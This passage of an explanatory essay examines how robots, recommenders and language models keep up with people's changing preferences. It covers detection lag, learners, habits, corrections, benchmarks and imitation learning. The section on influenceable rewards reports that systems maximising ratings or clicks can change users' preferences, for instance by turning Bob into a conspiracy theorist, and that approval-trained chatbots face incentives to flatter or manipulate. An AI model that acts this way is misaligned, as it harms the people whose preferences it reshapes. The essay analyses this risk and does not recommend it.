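where $\rho$ is the chance of a change at each step and $D$ is the average evidence that each new choice supplies, which is 0.83 here. At $\rho=5\%$, a robot that tolerates a 1% risk of a false alarm needs about five choices, and one that tolerates 0.1% needs about eight. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, gives the matching floor for an observer with no idea how often changes come. That floor is $\ln\gamma/D$, where $\gamma$ is the average number of observations between false alarms. One false alarm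 per thousand choices again costs the robot a delay of about eight.

So better inference can't remove this lag entirely. The robot can shorten it by getting more evidence from each observation or by knowing when to expect a change, which it can sometimes learn by watching. If the robot sees a stand mixer and ten kilos of flour arrive, it might put the chance of a change, $H$, at 50%. The old choices then drop out of the formula, and a single choice of B makes the robot 80% sure of B.

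Several methods for learning from behaviour already allow for change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* can recover a time-varying reward by assuming the reward switches as rarely as possible. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) estimates how a decision-maker's behaviour evolves, with medicine in mind, where knowledge and practice keep changing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps the size of its updates constant instead of shrinking them as data accumulate.

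A running average shows why constant updates help. Suppose the robot estimates how often the owner chooses A in the evening, and moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new choice. After the owner's preference changes, the estimate falls from 80% to below 50% in about seven choices, however long the history. But the estimate never settles, because each mistaken choice moves it as much as it would have on the first day.

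In principle, the robot can learn how often its owner's preferences change without being told. In one of Glaze and colleagues' tasks, people guessed which of two triangles on a screen had produced each star they saw. The probability that the source switched from one trial to the next varied by block, from 5% to 95%. Nobody told the participants these rates, but their guesses reflected them, though imperfectly. However, the participants saw many switches, while a robot whose owner changes their mind once a year has very little data from which to learn the rate.

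All of this is lag, since with enough further choices even the robot that assumes fixed preferences catches up.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The example assumes that the owner knows what they want and makes mistakes only at random. Someone new to baking may not know yet whether they want the board out. Chan and colleagues call their model of this case the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. It has several slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. In each round, the person names a machine, the robot decides which machine to play, and the person sees whether it pays out. The robot never sees the payouts, so it can learn only from the person's requests. Chan and colleagues measure the pair's *regret*, which is how much less the pair wins than it would have by always playing the best machine.

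The problem is easy if the person already knows the best machine and only sometimes names the wrong one by mistake. The robot plays whichever machine the person has named most often, and the pair's total expected regret stays finite however long they play. With two machines and a person who names the better one 80% of the time, Chan and colleagues' bound on that total equals the regret from five plays of the worse machine.

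The same robot can fail forever when the person is still learning. Suppose the person knows that one machine pays half the time and has never tried the other, which pays more. They try it once, lose, and ask for the familiar machine every time after that. The robot plays it, so neither learns that the other machine is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability, in which case the average loss per round never falls to zero. Unlike an expert's random slips, which cancel out, a learner's mistake can persist because it prevents the experience that would have corrected it.

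They then trained assistants for five kinds of simulated person, using four machines and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each kind of person's winnings changed with an assistant, compared with playing alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant models their learning | Assistant assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with a few random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
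| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to each machine's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the bottom left to the approximate method they used to train the assistants. The model of learning doesn't have to be exactly right. An assistant built for the person in the top row also helped the next three, but one built for the person in the third row left the person in the top row 2.18 worse off.

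The person who switches machines after every loss gambles poorly because they keep abandoning good ones. But they are easy to help, because the robot can infer from each request whether the last play paid. With a suitable assistant, their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Similarly, in a kitchen, an owner who reacts visibly to every result may be easier to help than one who quietly makes good decisions.

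The robot can also influence what the person learns, as well as watch. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person asks most often for the machine with the best record, some robot can ensure that the pair eventually plays the best machine almost all the time. This robot occasionally plays each of the other machines so that the person sees what those machines pay. It still gets its information from the person's behaviour.

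A learner's choices can even reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two actions that each produce an apple or a banana. If the outcome is pure chance, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A newcomer who tries the first action, gets an apple and tries it again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also built a simulation in which four different rewards lead an expert to behave identically. The observer learned nothing from watching the expert, but became almost certain of the true reward after watching a fairly reliable learner for 500 attempts.

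The observer has to know that it is watching a learner, though. In a small grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer started by giving the true reward a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, observers that mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, had barely raised that probability. The early attempts misled the observer most in both cases, which gives researchers a reason to let people practise before recording them. Mistakes about the details of how the learner learns mattered less. For one simulated learner, observers with a wide range of wrong settings still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

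These people were all simulated and followed simple rules. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the rule a learner follows. Their weakest assumption is that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an observer can treat the learner's most recent action as the best one. If the largest possible reward is 1, the observer's total regret exceeds the learner's by at most 1. It therefore loses almost nothing by watching someone learn, beyond the time that person needs anyway.

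When the best action isn't available, a robot needs to know how much the person values the others. To estimate these values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner follows the Boltzmann model and that the learner's own estimates become accurate. An observer that only counts choices then gets steadily closer to the true values, provided the learner keeps choosing every option now and then. In a typical case, the observer's average error falls roughly tenfold between the hundredth choice and the ten-thousandth, ignoring a slowly growing factor. Most of the remaining error comes from the observer's difficulty in reading the learner, and less from the learner's own ignorance.

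While a person keeps experimenting, the observer's estimate of their preferences lags slightly behind. If they give up on an option after one unlucky try, the estimate becomes biased, because their later behaviour will not show that they would have liked it.

### Data that arrive in batches

The robots above update after every choice, but developers often collect data, freeze it, train on it and release the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that running one reward-learning method on the same person at two different times can produce two different reward functions. Each function describes the person as they were when the data was collected.

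Suppose the developers collect data for 30 days, train for seven, and then use the model for 30 days while they collect the next batch. At release the average observation is already 22 days old, and by the last day it is 52 days old. None of the new evidence reaches the robot during that month, so even a perfect rule for detecting changes can't help it. If the developers train each new model on everything they have collected, the old evidence also outweighs the new. If a person changes their mind after twelve monthly batches, it may take another twelve for their new choices to balance the old ones.

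This is also lag, but the remedy is to train more often or let the robot update between releases, neither of which requires the owner to participate. A recommender system that updates hourly from clicks avoids most of the delay, while the clip comparisons the owner made one Sunday go out of date as fast as the February footage.

### Wishes that never show in behaviour

Some preferences never show up in behaviour, however long the robot watches. The owner might love a rack on the wall but not have one. In the choice model, the probability of picking A over B doesn't depend on how much the owner values a rack, so each evening's footage leaves the robot's estimate of that value unchanged.

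Constraints on what a person can do can be worse, because they make the person's behaviour evidence for the wrong preference. Suppose an owner wants the board on the high shelf but leaves it on the counter every night because a bad shoulder keeps them from reaching the shelf. A robot that assumes they can reach it adds 1.39 to the log-odds for the counter each time, so it becomes more confident that they want the board there.

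Habit has the same effect. Suppose the owner now wants B instead of A, but on nine evenings out of ten uses A out of habit. On the tenth they stop to think, and pick B 80% of the time. They therefore choose A on 92% of evenings. The robot that assumes a 5% chance of change detected the simple change of mind in about three choices, but it misses this one. Perhaps twice a year it will see two B's in a row and switch, then switch back at the next A. Adding habit to its model wouldn't be enough either, because "wants A and slips 8% of the time" and "wants B but mostly acts from habit" predict the same choices.

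Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. Someone who always takes the same action may strongly prefer it or may not care at all. For at least one of these two people, an observer's estimate of the rewards will be off by a fixed amount on average, whatever method the observer uses and however long they watch. The difference matters when the usual hook breaks, because only an indifferent owner will accept any other place.

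This is bias, and more of the same footage won't remove it, though a different kind of observation might. If the owner moves house, the old routine stops working and they have to choose again for a few weeks. If someone tells the robot which shelves the owner can reach, it stops misreading what it sees each night. Better inference can reduce bias when it takes in facts about the person's circumstances.

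Language models make a related mistake even with up-to-date preferences. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, a user's stated preference still holds, but it should be set aside in one situation. An assistant that knows a user loves horror films should use that when the user wants something to watch, but probably not when they want a present for a nephew. The eight models tested applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs for which they wrote their own replies. More recent data wouldn't fix this, because the error is about when a preference applies.

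### What one correction does

If the owner says "I want it in B from now on" and the robot treats such statements as 99% reliable, the statement shifts the log-odds by $\ln 99=4.6$, about as much as five or six ordinary choices.

One correction isn't enough for the robot that assumes fixed preferences. After 20 old choices its log-odds were 16.6, and the correction lowers them to 12.0. The robot still favours A at odds of about 170,000 to one and needs another 14 choices to switch, unless the owner makes the same correction four times. Because it cannot represent a change in preferences, it treats a statement about what the owner wants now as weak evidence about a permanent preference.

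The robot that allows a 5% chance of change starts with log-odds of at most 2.9 against B. The same sentence lowers them to −1.7 or less, so the robot immediately assigns B a probability of at least 84%. Participation removes the lag here only because the robot's model already allowed people to change their minds. With such a model, the correction replaces the two or three choices that the robot would otherwise have needed to observe.

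The value of those choices depends on how often they come. A listener gives a music app three choices in ten minutes, while someone decorating a Christmas tree gives their robot one a year, so the robot would hang the wrong baubles for two or three Christmases. When choices are frequent and mistakes do little harm, correcting the robot may not be worth the person's time.

A correction sometimes tells the robot no more than another observation would. If people are right only 80% of the time when they correct the robot, a correction shifts the log-odds by 1.39, the same as a single choice of B. It also adds no more than a choice if the owner moves the board to B and the robot counts this as one more choice rather than as an instruction for the future. And if the owner tells the robot to use "the usual place" out of the same habit that determines what they do in the evenings, the correction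 repeats the bias.

Habit can also easily undo a good correction. The owner says B, and the robot becomes 84% sure of it. The owner then puts the board in A out of habit two nights in a row, and the robot returns to about 80% for A. It treats a change back to A as just as plausible as the original change of mind. To keep the correction, the robot also has to learn that what this owner does with the board is poor evidence of what they want.

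A correction can also be too narrow. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date, separates direct conflicts from those that spread to other facts. For example, when an owner mentions that they have become vegetarian, this also changes what belongs on the shopping list and in the freezer, and which pan they will need on Sunday, even though they mentioned none of these.

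### Stated and unstated changes in language models

Language models offer a practical test of this lag, because a conversation can contain both behaviour and corrections. In the simplest case, the user states each change outright and the whole conversation stays in the model's context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to one item and asked for its current value. Of the 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were earlier values of the right item. The model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without updates, so length did not cause the errors.

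Repeating an old value close to the question made the same model much more likely to answer with an old value. It did so 76% to 95% of the time in dialogues about food, music and learning preferences. Labelling the repeated value as historical reduced this to about a quarter.

Even when the model answered with an old value, its internal state still contained the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that state, and it gave the current value an average probability of 85%. They trace the error to *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the answer. If four old values and one current value score equally, the old ones together get 80% of the attention. This resembles the robot whose 20 old choices outweigh the new ones, except that the model already has the new answer and fails to select it. When the model was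 asked directly for the current value, redirecting its attention corrected most of these errors without retraining.

Newer models can track simple updates but still make errors when the history is complicated. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 attempts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Given logs of 2,048 dependent operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both were right every time when the prompt stated the current state.

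*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case, in which the user never states the new preference. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model must pick which of five replies she would like best, and one of the wrong replies usually fits her old preference.

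All 25 models in the main test gave wrong answers that matched the old preference more often than chance would predict, but the effect was modest. On average, 29% of their wrong answers matched the old preference, against 25% if errors were spread evenly, and accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 53% overall, though every score is lower because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history.

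The models also didn't behave like the robot that adds up evidence. In two of the three sets of conversations, they did worse when the new preference appeared more often than the old one. Standard search tools worsened the results because they rarely retrieved a conversation about a promotion for a question about philosophy, since the two don't resemble each other.

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of participation, using 200 questions and two newer models. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well.

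That is good evidence that telling a system about a change helps, but it doesn't show that telling it was necessary. Three human annotators who knew the old preference read the conversation about the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 87% of a sample of 60 questions, so the conversation contained clues that people could use. A supporter of better inference can reasonably say that the added sentence made up for poor inference. Even with the added sentence, Astra still got about half the questions wrong.

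The benchmark may also make inference look safer than it is. A language model wrote both the life events and the preferences that followed from them, so the inferences the benchmark counts as correct are partly stereotypes. Many real executives, for example, enjoy a Socratic argument. In Li and colleagues' survey of 160 people, only about one life event in six substantially changed the related preferences. An assistant that knows only about the event should therefore be about 82% sure that those preferences haven't changed substantially. With the points used in the earlier robot example (10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for a question), guessing scores about 6.5 on average and asking scores 9, so the event is most useful as a sign that the assistant should ask.

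### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To compare the two approaches fairly, an experimenter must know what people want without relying on their behaviour or their corrections. One way is to assign the goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they measured how reliable people were. In this comparison, each participant would be paid to keep a kitchen in a certain state. At a random moment the experimenter would change the goal, then leave the new one in place for a long time.

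The experimenter would then plot the average gap between the robot's estimate and the assigned goal against the number of choices since the change. The height at which the curve levels off is the bias, and everything above that height is lag. The number of choices it takes to level off measures the delay from inferring the new goal instead of asking about it. The goal has to stay fixed until the curve is level, because stopping too early would make slow learning look like bias.

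Four groups of people would work with four robots:

- One robot only watches and assumes that preferences are fixed.
- One only watches, but has the best available model of how people change and learn.
- One has that same model and also receives live corrections.
- One has that model and receives as many deliberate statements as the robot with live corrections, but about recordings of a different robot.

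Comparing the last two groups would show whether people need to respond to the robot's current mistakes or only need to communicate deliberately. Every minute of a person's attention would count against a method. Some participants in each group would practise the old goal until it became a habit, and others would find one cupboard locked, with no information about the lock given to the robot.

If better inference is enough, the robot that watches with a good model should become as accurate as the one with live corrections after a tolerable delay. The arithmetic above suggests that this will happen for participants who simply switch goals. It also suggests that the robot's error will level off too high for those with a habit or a locked cupboard, and that live corrections will help them only if the robot learns to discount what they do.

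Assigning goals to participants leaves out people who don't yet know what they want. To include them, an experimenter could let participants follow their own tastes, have them try every option at the end, and compare the robots' earlier estimates with participants' final choices. Chan and colleagues, like Giles and Chan, used simulated learners, and Li and colleagues used simulated users, so an experiment with real people would also test whether people learn the way these models assume.

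## Whether a system should follow every change in what people want

If we judge a robot by how quickly it adapts to changes in its owner's preferences, we assume that it should adapt to them. Adapting quickly keeps the robot from acting on preferences its owner no longer holds. However, the owner's latest choices may reflect tiredness or a bad mood, or may result from the robot's own behaviour.

### What it costs to work from old preferences

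In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) used a simulation to measure the harm done by stale predictions. Their dataset contained 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models. For each question, their system picked one of four answers for a user and received only that user's rating of that answer. They first trained the system on half of each user's ratings. Then, for some users, they reversed the ratings, so that the answers those users had liked best became the worst. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

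| Users with reversed ratings | No further learning | Keeps learning, always picks the predicted best | PEARL | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

With half the users reversed, a system that had stopped learning did no better than chance, and with three quarters reversed it did worse.

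PEARL is a method for forgetting selectively. Systems of this kind usually keep a matrix $A^{-1}$ that records how uncertain they are about each combination of features, and this uncertainty only shrinks as ratings come in. If $g$ is the list of features for the answer just picked, $r$ the user's rating and $\hat r$ the predicted rating, PEARL adds some uncertainty back whenever the error is larger than that user's recent average:

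$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets how much it adds. The uncertainty grows only in the direction of $g$. If a user who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the system begins testing long answers again but still relies on what it knows about how formal they should be.

In a simulation where half the users' preferences reversed, methods that learned only from the latest 200, 500 or 1,000 observations scored between 0.544 and 0.560, barely better than not learning at all. They discarded information that was still accurate along with what was outdated. Forgetting faster wasn't enough to do well, even though every change in the simulation was a real change in preference.

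These results are weaker evidence about real users than they appear in the table. Nobody in the dataset changed their mind, and reversing all of someone's ratings is a much stranger change than no longer liking short answers. When the ratings shifted gradually, PEARL finished at 0.641, against 0.605 for the system that always picked the predicted best option, but PEARL without selective forgetting reached 0.639. PEARL's advantage also took time to appear. After one pass through the data, it was about level with the simpler system when half the users had their ratings reversed, and behind it when a quarter did. The later passes reused the same interactions, about three per user, and real users wouldn't repeat them ten times.

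The simulated changes also all lasted. No user went back to their old tastes after a bad week, so the simulations leave out the main disadvantage of adapting quickly, which is that a system can do worse by following a passing mood.

### How often people reverse their own judgements

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Each patient's description gave eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. The same six cases appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

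The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and the 132 people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features conflicted. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their own usual answer about 34% of the time over six showings.

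These rates affect how fast a system can safely adapt. The earlier robot that assumed a 5% chance of change would switch wrongly about once every 30 choices if its owner slipped 20% of the time, but about once every 300 if the rate was 6%. A robot could therefore follow changes quickly on easy choices and wait for more evidence on hard ones.

### Telling a change of mind from a slip

To separate changes from noise, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random cases, correcting for chance agreement. If someone slips at random but keeps the same priorities, their answers should be inconsistent but their models similar, whereas a change in priorities should produce different models.

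They split people at the median on both measures. The last two columns below give readings that would justify following or ignoring what happened.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions | A reason to follow it | A reason to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature | They worked out what matters to them | They got tired and took a shortcut |
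| Steady | Changing | 49 | The same, but started by weighing more features | As above | As above |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way | They take each case seriously | Their views aren't formed yet |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed the weights a lot | They were revising their priorities | They answered partly at random |

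Sixty noisy answers aren't enough to estimate eight weights precisely, so even a person with fixed priorities will get a somewhat different model each time. This probably helps explain why people with unsteady answers also tended to have changing models (a rank correlation of 0.65). Agreement between models also fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the effect was small (a rank correlation of −0.12). This is better evidence of real change, because noise in the fitting should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight.

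The repeated cases could also help distinguish slips from changes of values, since two different answers to the same case within one 22-minute session are more likely to involve a slip. But the measure of steadiness combines these repeats with those from different days.

Keswani and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict each person's choices. Prediction error was 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. To see whether predictions became less accurate over time, they trained the networks on one session and tested them on the later ones. In the group unsteady on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

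If the logarithm in their regression is natural, it implies that error for networks trained on the first session rose from about 27% at the tenth later question to 31% at the 240th in the unsteady group. For people steady on both measures, it rose from about 15% to 17%. Staleness therefore added about four points to the unsteady group's error in roughly a week, but the two groups were already about twelve points apart at the start. Some of the unsteady group's rise also comes from how Keswani and colleagues sorted people, since they put people in that group partly for having models that changed between sessions.

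This evidence suggests that retraining a system every day for a week would improve it little and leave most of its errors. Real preferences may change more over months, and doctors choosing between real patients may be more consistent than laypeople choosing between invented ones.

The choices alone couldn't show why anyone changed. Suppose a participant ends up looking only at years of life gained. Their first session is the better guide to what they want if they changed because they were tired, but their last is better if they had thought it through. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons, which is an argument for participation.

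People's accounts of their own choices also contain errors. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers had the largest gap between these scores and their actual choices, because they used few features but reported using more. When participants ranked the features instead, the groups didn't differ significantly.

### Speed as a second signal

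A system can get more from each choice by also recording how long it took. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The larger the difference in value, the sooner that happens. Let $\Delta$ be the value of A minus the value of B, let $z$ be 1 when the person picks A and −1 when they pick B, and let $t$ be the time taken. In suitable units,

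$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

A person who picks A 80% of the time has an average $z$ of 0.6 and an average time of about 0.22, which gives a difference of 1.39. At a difference of 4, they would pick A 98% of the time and take about half as long.

Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. In a simulation, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on choices from two types of people, then tested it on those types and a third. Adding response times lowered its accuracy on the familiar types from 92.5% to 90.5% but raised it on the new type from 69.4% to 87.5%.

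The gain was smaller with real people. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, using response times raised accuracy on people the model hadn't trained on from 63.1% to 70.5% when it had 16 example choices, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% when it had four.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified, one-layer version of such a model can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The limit comes from how the one-layer version processes the choices, because under the choice model, how often someone picks A shows how strongly they prefer it.

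None of these people changed their minds during the experiments. Someone with new preferences resembles a new person, so a system that can adapt from 16 choices might adapt quickly after a change. But it would still have to work out which choices came after the change.

Response speed is also ambiguous. In the kidney study, people who took longer tended to give less steady answers, so a system could give less weight to hesitant choices. Yet people whose answers and models were both unsteady answered faster than those with unsteady answers and steady models. A quick answer can come from a strong preference, carelessness or habit. If an owner reaches for the old shelf without thinking, a robot that treats speed as a sign of strong preference will raise its confidence in a preference the owner has given up.

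### When the system changes what the person wants

A change can be lasting and sincere and still be the system's doing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. Normally, an action $a_t$ changes the state of the world, $s_t$. In the extended version it can also change $\theta_t$, which stands for everything that affects how the person judges outcomes, including their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences:

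$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The system influences the person if $\theta$ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing.

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and the system either shows him a theory at each of ten steps or never shows him any.

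| Who judges all ten steps | Always showing | Never showing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will therefore convert him. Over $H$ steps, conversion gives a total of $100(H-2)$, so it breaks even after two steps and raises the total from the third. The same paper proves this more generally for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't switch back. If the person's long-run average rating after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective.

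Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gets the click immediately but loses the person's trust later. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and finds a drawback in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
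| The person at the end | Yes, even in a single step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | No | Locks in whatever they wanted then |
| The person they would have become without the system | No | Can't help them develop beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | No | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Makes the system less capable and allows clickbait |
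| A version the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | The designer has to justify it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | No | One version's objection can block everything |

Serving the earlier self can go badly, even though it sounds cautious. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first encounters him, it will try to keep him one. Retraining it regularly may not help, because Bob will keep asking for more. In another of the paper's examples, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

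We can't tell from the scores which Bob is right. Suppose Bob instead dreads piano lessons, rates the first one at −100, and comes to love them. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would want the system to keep going. A rule based only on the ratings would treat the two cases alike, so somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The paper suggests that there may be no single correct rule, but points out that people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

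### Whether taking part helps

A person who takes part can tell the system that they have changed their mind, and why. They can also explain that they haven't. An owner who says "I'm just tired tonight" lets the robot know in one sentence that a different choice is temporary, which couldn't be learned from 60 choices about kidneys. This is probably the strongest argument for using participation to separate noise from change.

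Explicit instructions don't settle whose preferences count. The same paper imagines Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Both instructions are explicit, and the assistant overrules Alice whichever one it follows. It could do better if she had also said what should count as a real change of mind, such as making the same request on two different days.

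People who take part also respond to what the system does, which may change what they want. The January footage of the kitchen is out of date, but the robot can't have influenced it, so it is still useful as a record of what the owner wanted before the robot arrived. Behavioural data collected once a system is in use lack this advantage. A recommender can change the tastes of someone who scrolls through its feed, even if they aren't trying to teach it anything. The danger therefore comes from learning from people while influencing them, whether or not they mean to teach.

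*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups TAMER, which learns from a trainer's ratings, with recommenders because both use the person's judgement at each moment. But as Knox and Stone designed it, TAMER doesn't add up future ratings, so it wouldn't choose Bob's −100 now to get +100 later. It could still learn to do whatever pleases the trainer immediately, and chatbots trained on people's approval have a similar incentive to flatter or manipulate them.

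A shorter lag is therefore better only for some changes. When an owner wants the chopping board somewhere else, the robot can follow quickly, since a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to undo. When a mistake would be serious, or the robot may have caused the change itself, it should wait or ask.

### A trial that could settle the factual part

A useful trial would follow real people for several months and give them assistants that adapt at different speeds. Half of the people with each assistant could correct it, and the other half could only use it. A comparison group would have no assistant, to show how preferences change without one. Everyone would answer some questions twice within a few minutes, to measure slips, and would explain any change in their answers from one week to the next.

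At the start, participants would write down which kinds of change they would want an assistant to follow. At the end, they would stop using it for a few weeks and then judge a record of what it had done. If people with fast assistants were the most satisfied by both their initial standards and their later judgments, and their preferences had changed much as they did in the comparison group, that would be good evidence for fast assistants. If they disowned many of the changes their assistants had followed, or their tastes had drifted towards whatever was easiest to supply, the evidence would favour slower assistants. Comparing the two halves would show whether being able to correct an assistant protects people from its influence or increases it.

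By the end, some participants would probably approve of changes they had ruled out at the start. The trial could show how many did this, but not which of their two judgements an assistant should have followed.

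## Whether early correction stops bad behaviour from hardening in games and robots

Bad behaviour, such as a robot cramming pans into one cupboard, has hardened only if stopping it takes more corrections or more training in week ten than in week one. Supporters of early correction point to three problems that arise when nobody steps in: agents that copy recorded behaviour drift into situations the recordings don't cover, policies exploit a reward model that nobody updates, and neural networks overfit their earliest experience. All three can do damage, but only overfitting gives a reason to expect the same correction to work less well later.

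### Errors that compound

Suppose a robot learns to carry a full pan to the hob by copying recordings of its owner. The job takes $T=100$ steps, and in situations like those in the recordings the robot picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon=1\%$. A step costs nothing if it goes right and at most 1 if it goes wrong. One wrong action may take the arm somewhere the owner's arm never was, such as behind the tap. The recordings show no way back from there, so in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The chance of at least one error is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a ruined attempt costs at most $T$, so the robot's extra cost compared with the owner's is at most

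$$T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon=100$$

That is also the loss from getting every step wrong, so with these numbers the bound guarantees nothing. The average loss in this worst case is about 37, because the first error often comes late or not at all. The square matters more than the exact figure, because doubling the length of the job quadruples the bound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot attempts the job, and the owner says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The robot adds these answers to its examples, retrains on all of them and tries again. Because the examples now come from situations the robot gets itself into, a 1% error rate on them means roughly a 1% error rate in practice.

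Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total cost if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the owner then finishes the job. The robot's extra cost is the sum of what its own choices add at each step:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))-Q^*(s_t,\pi^*(s_t))\big]\le u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the robot's policy, $\pi^*$ is the owner's, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost. The full result has another term, which shrinks as the rounds continue. If the owner can correct any mistake in about one step, $u$ is 1 and the extra cost is at most about 1, compared with 100 for copying. If a mistake empties the pan onto the floor, $u$ may be close to 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

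This derivation does not depend on when the rounds take place. A robot that has copied recordings for a year can start DAgger afterwards and get the same guarantee. Corrections from the first rounds may become less useful, because they cover situations that the robot stops getting into as it improves. DAgger therefore supports correcting the robot's own mistakes whenever they appear.

It is also a lot of work for the owner, who has to name the right action in thousands of situations while the robot is in control. In a later version called HG-DAgger, the owner takes over when the robot gets into trouble, and the robot learns to copy the owner's actions.

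### Reward models that nobody updates

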